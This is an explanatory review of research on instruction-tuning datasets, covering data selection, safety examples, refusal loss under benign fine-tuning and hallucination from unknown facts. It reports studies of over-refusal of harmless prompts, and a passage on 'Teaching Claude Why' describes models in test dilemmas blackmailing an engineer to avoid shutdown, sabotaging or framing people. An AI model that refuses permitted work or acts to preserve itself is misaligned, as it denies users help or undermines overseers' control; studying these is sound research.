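The people who chose LIMA's data and Meta's 27,540 examples by hand knew what the model was for, which helps explain why they did so much better than elaborate methods that can barely beat random selection. LIMA's developers wanted a helpful assistant and looked for examples of one, much as RDS+ selects examples that match its queries. They also balanced their sources and added examples of what early versions did badly. IFD and perplexity don't take into account the model's purpose, the balance of sources or the weaknesses of earlier versions.

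To make the actual Tulu 2 dataset from the same pool, people cut Open Orca from 4.1 million examples to 30,000 and kept essentially all of ShareGPT, which became a third of the mixture. The model trained on their 326,000 examples averaged 49.5, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 44.5 for plain random selection. RDS+, with selection guided by queries from the tests, scored 1.4 points higher than the human selection.

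Hand curation doesn't always give the best results, however. On the Tulu 3 pool, the official hand-made mixture averaged 73.3 across the seven tests, slightly below both kinds of random selection. But its developers had also included data on safety and precise instructions, which those tests don't measure.

Random selection also looks better when someone has already curated the pool. Xia and colleagues sampled from OpenHermes, a collection of chosen datasets mostly with responses from GPT-4, so even a random sample contained mostly usable answers. But a random sample from an unbalanced pool keeps the imbalance. If Meta's team had taken 27,540 random examples from a pool like Tulu 2's, about 25,900 would have come from FLAN and Open Orca, and fewer than 500 from ShareGPT.

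## Effects on refusals and factual accuracy

Curating by hand also lets developers add behaviour that their data pool lacks. Zhou and colleagues included 13 toxic or malicious prompts in LIMA's 1,000 examples. They wrote responses that declined all or part of each request and explained why.

### Refusals missing from the data

LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but did worse when a prompt only implied a harmful purpose. Zhou and colleagues didn't report results for a version trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how many of the safe responses were due to those examples.

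In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The safety prompts came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 examples began to reduce harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

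The wording of the safety prompts mattered too. "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" are requests for the same information, but models whose safety examples were all questions followed harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were instructions. Even the model with no safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote in support of the claim when told to. Safety data therefore has to vary in phrasing as well as topic.

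Some public datasets contain refusals by accident. ShareGPT includes refusals from ChatGPT, so models trained on it inherit some of ChatGPT's caution. A developer who replaces ShareGPT with another source could lose those refusals without noticing.

### Too many refusals

Adding more safety examples eventually made the models overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of them. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If "shoot" appears in the training data only in requests that the model should refuse, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain the word.

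The wording of the responses can also contribute. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety responses were written. They compared ordinary refusals, which open with a stock apology and then give reasons, with the apology alone and the reasons alone. They also tried two versions of the reasons, one that named what the user had asked for and one that referred only to "such a request". The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with prompts from four test sets, two of harmful prompts and two of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

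| Safety responses | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Apology only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reasons, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the apology and naming the request doubled compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts. The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on the usual refusals, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. The change made the model slightly less safe. The effect was larger for Mistral 7B, whose compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 8%. Kim and Kim think a stock apology makes a model more likely to link refusal with superficial features of the prompt. A uniform style helped models in the SCAR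 experiments, but a uniform opening seems to have done harm here.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) disputes that refusal examples cause over-refusal. It reports that over-refusal grew as models became safer under its own training method, as it did under the method of Bianchi and colleagues. This suggests that over-refusal can have other causes, but stock apologies could still make it worse.

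### Losing refusals through ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further tuning on ordinary public data could weaken a model's refusals. They used chat models, which already refused harmful requests, unlike the base models that Bianchi and colleagues used. Alpaca had this effect on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat, and Dolly had it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was tuned on Alpaca, GPT-4 gave its worst harmfulness rating to 31.8% of the model's responses to harmful instructions. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to between 20% and 22%, but the model was still less safe than before the tuning.

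Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In their main experiment, tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 models, and tuning on Dolly did so in 18 of 21. Tuning on mathematics problems or medical questions mostly left refusals intact. Those datasets don't teach refusal either, so a lack of refusals in the new data can't fully explain the loss.

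Cao and colleagues found that every tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, including models that complied with most of the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues had suggested that a model might forget its safety training. In the tuned models, the internal signal had weakened at the point where the response begins, but Cao and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the loss of refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which ordinary tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. This would also explain why refusals are easy to restore.

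*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other explanations, including the possibility that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. Similarity between the new data and the original safety data may also matter. None of these explanations requires the new data to contain anything harmful, so filtering out toxic examples won't solve the problem.

### Facts the base model doesn't know

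Even a correct training response can make a model less accurate if it states a fact that the base model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to make claims whether or not it has a basis for them. This would be a more specific fault than imitating a confident style without the underlying ability.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. The researchers first asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and sorted the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model answered. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size from each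 group, and on a natural mixture in which 36% of the facts were unknown.

The next table compares accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, with accuracy after 50 passes. The last two columns cover only questions that the base model reliably answered correctly before tuning.

| Training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Reliably known, best point | Reliably known, 50 passes |
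|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the reliably known questions wrong. The harm appeared late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from a mixed dataset made almost no difference.

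Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 at the best stopping point to 38.8 after 50 passes.

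The researchers then replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The tuned model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer reduced that accuracy. Its correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, and its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

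These results suggest that the quality of a response depends partly on what the model already knows. Even a careful expert's true, clear and complete response could harm one model but not another that already knows the fact. The results also count against the strongest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If tuning taught only a format, the reliably known facts should have worked as well as the sometimes known ones, but they were three points worse. However, the study covers only one model and short answers. Many developers also make only a few passes over their data, so the risk is probably greatest for small datasets repeated many times, as LIMA's was.

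### Guessing or interference

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When half the training facts were unknown, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Its accuracy stayed stable when all the training facts were known.

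As a more realistic test, they also tuned that model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its level before tuning and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the runs. Ordinary instruction data can therefore reduce factual accuracy, but much less than a dataset in which half the facts are unknown to the model.

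Kaplan and colleagues doubt that the main cause is a learned habit of guessing. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds should encourage guessing, since the model can't have known either. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code caused a drop between the two. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

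This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about places with odd codes without guessing about real cities, and the habit might spread more easily to names that look alike. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts of one type, such as locations, made the model less accurate on types absent from the training data, such as founders. They took this as support for the guessing explanation.

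Changing the training method can limit the damage even when the data stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from the predictions of an earlier version of itself. This reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points and the drop after training on Alpaca from 7.4 points to 1.7, with a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate.

### Good conduct in new situations

No dataset can include every situation in which a model might do harm, so developers need examples that teach a model how to behave in new situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the tests the model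 used software tools on its own.

The researchers first tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions about ethics and honesty, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the model was more likely to reason about its values instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

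A much smaller dataset, of 3 million tokens, worked just as well. It contains conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude responds in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. The model itself faces no dilemma and uses no tools. Training on scenarios resembling the test had improved results on the test but not on separate automated audits for a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Training directly on a test can therefore make it less useful as a warning, because the score improves while the wider problem remains.

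Response quality was crucial to the advice dataset. Claude drafted each prompt and response and then revised both. The rate of misconduct was 19% when the responses weren't revised and 2% when the prompts weren't, and the 2% was within the margin of error of the full method. But these results come from Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings.

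They also call diversity crucial, though their evidence for that is weaker. In one reinforcement learning experiment, they kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. Misconduct fell somewhat faster during training, even though the tools were never needed, but this result may not apply to instruction tuning. The advice dataset suggests that variety of format isn't always necessary, since its prompts drew on different parts of the constitution but all led to the same kind of conversation.

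## How large open datasets are built now

In 2023 Nathan Lambert saw no easy way to fix the open instruction datasets. A year later he was working on the problem at the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of 939,344 examples and how the team made it. They used it to tune the same base models Meta had used for its Llama 3.1 chat models. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 65.1 over twelve tests, compared with 62.9 for Meta's. At 70 billion parameters, the averages were 76.2 for Tülu 3 and 74.1 for Meta's model.

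This nearly reverses the Llama 2 result, but the Tulu 3 models also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. After instruction tuning alone, they averaged 60.6 and 72.6, slightly below Meta's finished models. The team had also used the same twelve tests to choose its data. Still, the new dataset was far better than Tulu 2's, with 8-billion-parameter Llama models averaging 60.1 after instruction tuning on it and 48.3 on the older data.

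### Prompts from users and personas

The team started with 23.3 million candidate prompts, nearly 22 million of which came from OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of maths problems. They kept 50,000 of the maths prompts from that collection and about two-thirds of everything else. FLAN V2 supplied 89,982 examples, just under 10% of the mixture.

Lambert and colleagues reviewed each public dataset by hand for variety and clear licensing. They took 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They left out ShareGPT, although it had produced the best chat model in the Camels comparison, because its users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training.

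The public data still had few examples of some skills, so the team had GPT-4o write new prompts. A model asked for a coding problem thousands of times in the same words tends to repeat itself, so the team added a different persona to each request, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", from a public list of about 250,000. This produced about 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. These make up 30% of the mixture. Personas probably vary the setting of a problem more than the skill it needs, since a word problem about a baker and one about a nurse can require the same arithmetic.

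### New responses, and the removal of test questions

The team kept existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them. For example, they took only the GPT-4 conversations from WildChat. They used GPT-4o to replace responses from weaker models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions to the new Python problems. Replacing weaker responses with those of a stronger model had already worked for GPT4-Alpaca, on a much smaller scale.

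Public datasets can also contain questions from the tests, which raise a model's score without making it more capable. To find them, Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight or more tokens shared by a test question and a training prompt. They counted the two as overlapping if these runs covered more than half of the question. For example, a 40-token question that shares a run of 25 tokens with a training prompt is 62.5% covered, so it counts as overlapping.

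This method can catch a maths problem with only the numbers changed, but it misses a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried embeddings, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on a similar subject. The clean-up removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths problems. Average scores dropped slightly after these removals, perhaps because some of the earlier scores had come from questions the models had already seen in training.

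### What each part contributes

To set the proportions, the team first built a separate mixture for each skill, ignoring the others, to estimate how high each score could go. They then combined these mixtures, added data where the combined model lagged, and cut back very large sources. After settling on the final mixture, they removed one part at a time and retuned Llama 3.1 8B after each removal.

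| Training data | Average | GSM | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

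Each part of the mixture mattered mainly for the skill it was meant to teach. WildChat makes up about a tenth of the mixture, and removing it cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%. Lambert and colleagues say that the persona data improved every skill it targeted, but the GSM score rose slightly without it. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, which accounts for the whole drop in the average. The persona prompts used IFEval's own 25 types of constraint, so the IFEval gain also came from training on the kinds of instruction in the test.

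The team didn't replace the data it removed, so each of these runs also had fewer examples. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though, because five runs on the full mixture with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. When the team trained on representative samples of increasing size, the average score kept rising up to the full mixture. Scores on GSM rose substantially, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell.

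The effect of the final proportions is less certain. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, random samples from Tulu 3's sources did slightly better than the official mixture on seven tests, so much of the benefit may come from choosing good sources. Even the full mixture produced a weak chat model on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 12.4% until preference training raised it to 33.5%.

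### Prompts written by a chat model

Hugging Face's developers had a problem much like Meta's. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that their 1.7-billion-parameter base model was better than others of its size, but when they tuned it on public datasets such as OpenHermes 2.5, it performed worse than the chat versions of those models. So they built SmolTalk, a public dataset of 1.1 million examples, more than half of them new.

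The largest part, at 431,000 conversations, comes from a method called Magpie. Chat models work with transcripts in which a special marker opens the user's turn. If the transcript stops right after that marker, the model writes a typical user request, which it can then answer. Magpie needs no seed tasks, so its prompts don't all derive from one short list, as Self-Instruct's did, but they do reflect the kinds of request one model is likely to generate.

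SmolTalk's developers had Llama 3.1 405B write a million three-turn conversations, with background instructions to keep the topics balanced. They then used smaller models to remove unsafe, low-scoring and near-duplicate conversations. They filtered a set of prompts with detailed constraints more strictly. They generated 550,000 of these instructions and kept 56,300 after removing those with contradictory constraints or incorrect responses. They then removed about a third of the remainder for sharing a ten-word sequence with the IFEval benchmark, which left 36,000.

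The developers compared several datasets by tuning their base model for one pass on each. MagPie-Pro is an earlier public dataset made with the same method and a smaller Llama model.

| Dataset | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 30.0 | 1.02 | 42.9 | 12.8 |
| UltraChat | 27.3 | 4.66 | 30.4 | 9.1 |
| MagPie-Pro, single turns | 30.5 | 4.31 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| MagPie-Pro, several turns | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 | 7.8 |
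| SmolTalk's Magpie conversations | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 | 13.6 |
| All of SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 | 18.6 |

Adding conversation turns improved Magpie-Pro's result on the two-turn MT-Bench. All three Magpie sets gave poor GSM scores, so prompts generated by a chat model evidently need to be supplemented with other data. The full SmolTalk includes 162,000 maths examples from two existing collections, one chosen because it helped on GSM and the other because it helped on MATH. OpenHermes 2.5's MT-Bench score is so close to the bottom of the scale that a formatting failure seems a more likely cause than bad answers.

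### Tulu 3 and SmolTalk side by side

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label the Tulu 3 and SmolTalk datasets by task and quality. The model rated more than 80% of the prompts in each as good or excellent, and about 10% as poor or very poor. The datasets differ much more in content. Maths makes up 36% of Tulu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 10% of Tulu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. Only 5% of Tulu 3's examples have more than one turn, compared with 70% of SmolTalk's.

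The researchers then tried to combine the best of Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. They took a representative sample of about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept only those with top-rated prompts and highly rated responses. This left 80,000 examples, but only 12% were requests for information, compared with 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on coding when trained on this selection than on either sample. Relaxing the thresholds for underrepresented tasks restored 3,000 examples and raised the main coding score from 48.8 to 51.2, slightly above the Tulu 3 sample's.

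The relaxed rule, applied to the full datasets, produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6 over 14 tests when trained on TuluTalk, 51.4 on SmolTalk and 50.3 on Tulu 3. Djuhera and colleagues show that a developer can use 27% fewer examples than SmolTalk has without losing performance. They also conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but a 0.2-point lead over SmolTalk is too small to show that, and they didn't train on 808,000 random examples from the two datasets for comparison.

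### Olmo 3's two million examples

The Allen Institute more than doubled its instruction data a year after Tulu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two public sets, one of 2.15 million examples for a model that answers directly and one of 2.27 million for a model that reasons at length first. The direct set has three times as many WildChat prompts as Tulu 3, along with 228,000 examples of using software tools. GPT-4.1 rewrote responses that had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

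Adding more logs from real users also added more of the prompts that users often write. The team removed requests for images, which the model can't produce, and reduced the number of bare greetings. Role-play was so common in a chat set for reinforcement learning that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times among 57,819 examples, and the team limited each character to ten appearances.

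To decide what belonged in the direct set, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 examples from an earlier mixture and added up to 100,000 of one kind at a time. These are some of the results for a model from the previous Olmo generation:

| Training data | Average | BBH | Coding | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| With WildChat | 30.9 | 30.7 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |
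| With FLAN | 30.3 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 60.3 | 5.8 |
| With precise instructions | 30.7 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| With safety data | 27.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 |

FLAN improved reasoning here without harming chat, so it can be useful in a limited amount. It makes up 4% of the finished set. Safety data lowered the coding score by nine points, whereas Lambert and colleagues had found that it hardly affected other skills. Safety data may do more harm in a small mixture, where it can make up almost half of the data.

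The team ran similar experiments for the reasoning set and kept at least part of every dataset, because each had generally helped on at least one test. This standard is generous, because with nine tests and some noise in each, a useless dataset would often appear to help on at least one.

After instruction tuning alone, the 32-billion-parameter direct model scored 74.4 on MATH and had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 42.2%. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised these to 93.4 and 59.8%. Qwen 3 32B, a strong model whose training data isn't public, scored 84.3 and 67.9% with its reasoning mode off. Public data can now produce a competitive assistant, but part of its performance comes from training after instruction tuning.

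### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Rewriting responses with a better model worked well when the old responses came from GPT-3, but it works less reliably once the model being trained is good. Ettinger and colleagues further trained their instruction-tuned reasoning model on responses from Qwen 3 32B, and the model got worse. They think it had already learned nearly all it could by imitation.

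The same responses became useful again when the team paired each one with an answer from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and trained their own model to prefer the better of the two. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025 and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding test, but its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. In such training, the gap between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. When the team updated an older method of building comparisons by using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the answers, the results didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

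A teacher's responses also have to suit the student. Hugging Face made a simpler version of SmolTalk for its models with 135 and 360 million parameters, leaving out tool use and the hardest Magpie examples. *SwaFlow* (November 2026), a paper mainly about a different kind of language model, reported tuning conventional models on one pass over Olmo 3's direct set. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 48.1% to 44.6% for a model with 150 million parameters, but rose from 60.4% to 61.4% for one with a billion. A small model may use up its limited capacity copying responses that are too complex for it. The work of Gekhman and colleagues on unknown facts suggests another risk, since a stronger teacher's responses are more likely to include facts that the student never learned.

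### Choosing data from a model's mistakes

Olmo 3's data has become a starting point for other projects. In September 2026, a team at the chip maker AMD released Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token. The team first tuned it on about 2.9 million examples (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). Olmo 3's reasoning set made up more than three-quarters of these, and the rest were maths, science and programming examples from newer Nvidia datasets.

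When that mixture stopped helping, they chose 512,000 examples for a final phase according to what the model got wrong. They divided the data into maths, code and everything else, and selected for the first two in three steps:

1. The model answers questions that the team has set aside. A judge model compares each answer with a reference and, for every failure, writes an account of the error and of the training data that might fix it.
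2. A larger model condenses these accounts into a list of search queries, each with a weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. Each query retrieves the examples whose embeddings are closest to its own.

If a domain has a budget of $B$ examples and the team reserves a share $\alpha$ of it for random sampling, a query with weight $w_i$ retrieves

$$k_i = (1-\alpha)\,w_i\,B$$

examples. With a budget of 100,000, a fifth of it reserved and a weight of 0.3, that is 24,000. The random share keeps some breadth in the selection, and everything outside maths and code comes from random sampling alone.

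Like RDS+, this method searches for examples that resemble a target, but the target is a description of the model's weaknesses rather than sample test questions. For comparison, the team ran the final phase from the same starting model on 512,000 randomly sampled examples. The average over eleven tests was 72.9 with random sampling and 74.4 with the chosen examples. IFEval rose by 4.8 points, AIME 2025 by 3.6 and a coding test by 3.2, while AIME 2024 fell by 0.5.

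The largest gain was therefore in following precise instructions, which the method didn't target. Training on hard maths and code might also improve that skill, but the gain could also be due to chance. The comparison appears to rest on one run each. When Lambert and colleagues tuned their 70-billion-parameter model with three different seeds, its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Their 8-billion-parameter model varied far less, so it is unclear how much of the 1.5 points would reappear if the runs were repeated.

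The method also needs a larger model to write the queries, a judge, embeddings for the whole pool, and questions with reference answers. The need for reference answers favours maths and code. A tactful email has no reference answer, so the method would miss a model's failures at writing one.

### What a few teachers pass on

These datasets have far more varied prompts than Alpaca or FLAN, but their responses come from only a few models. Based on counts from Ettinger and colleagues, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated the responses for about 78% of Olmo 3's reasoning set. Developers who reuse a dataset can end up training on responses from a model they didn't choose. Instella-MoE's developers reused Olmo 3's set, so roughly 60% of their first mixture also came from QwQ-32B.

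The number of examples also overstates the variety of prompts. Olmo 3's reasoning set has 753,000 examples from OpenThoughts' maths questions, but OpenThoughts repeats each question about 16 times with different answers, so there are only around 47,000 distinct questions.

Some of what a teacher model passes on is easy to detect. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses that named other developers, repeated themselves at length, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also ran tests on the code for their new Python problems and used programs to check whether responses to precise instructions met every constraint. Most chat responses can't be checked this way. Filters like these will miss confident errors about history or advice that always follows the same structure, and a judge model with the same habits may rate such responses highly.

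Developers also use benchmarks to decide which skills are missing, so a skill that no benchmark measures is unlikely to get a dataset. Even with a dataset, a model may learn a skill only narrowly. After instruction tuning, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter direct model scored 87.7 on IFEval but only 29.7 on IFBench, which tests the same ability with constraints the developers had held out. IFBench is harder for all models, and Qwen 3 32B showed a similar gap (87.5 and 31.3).
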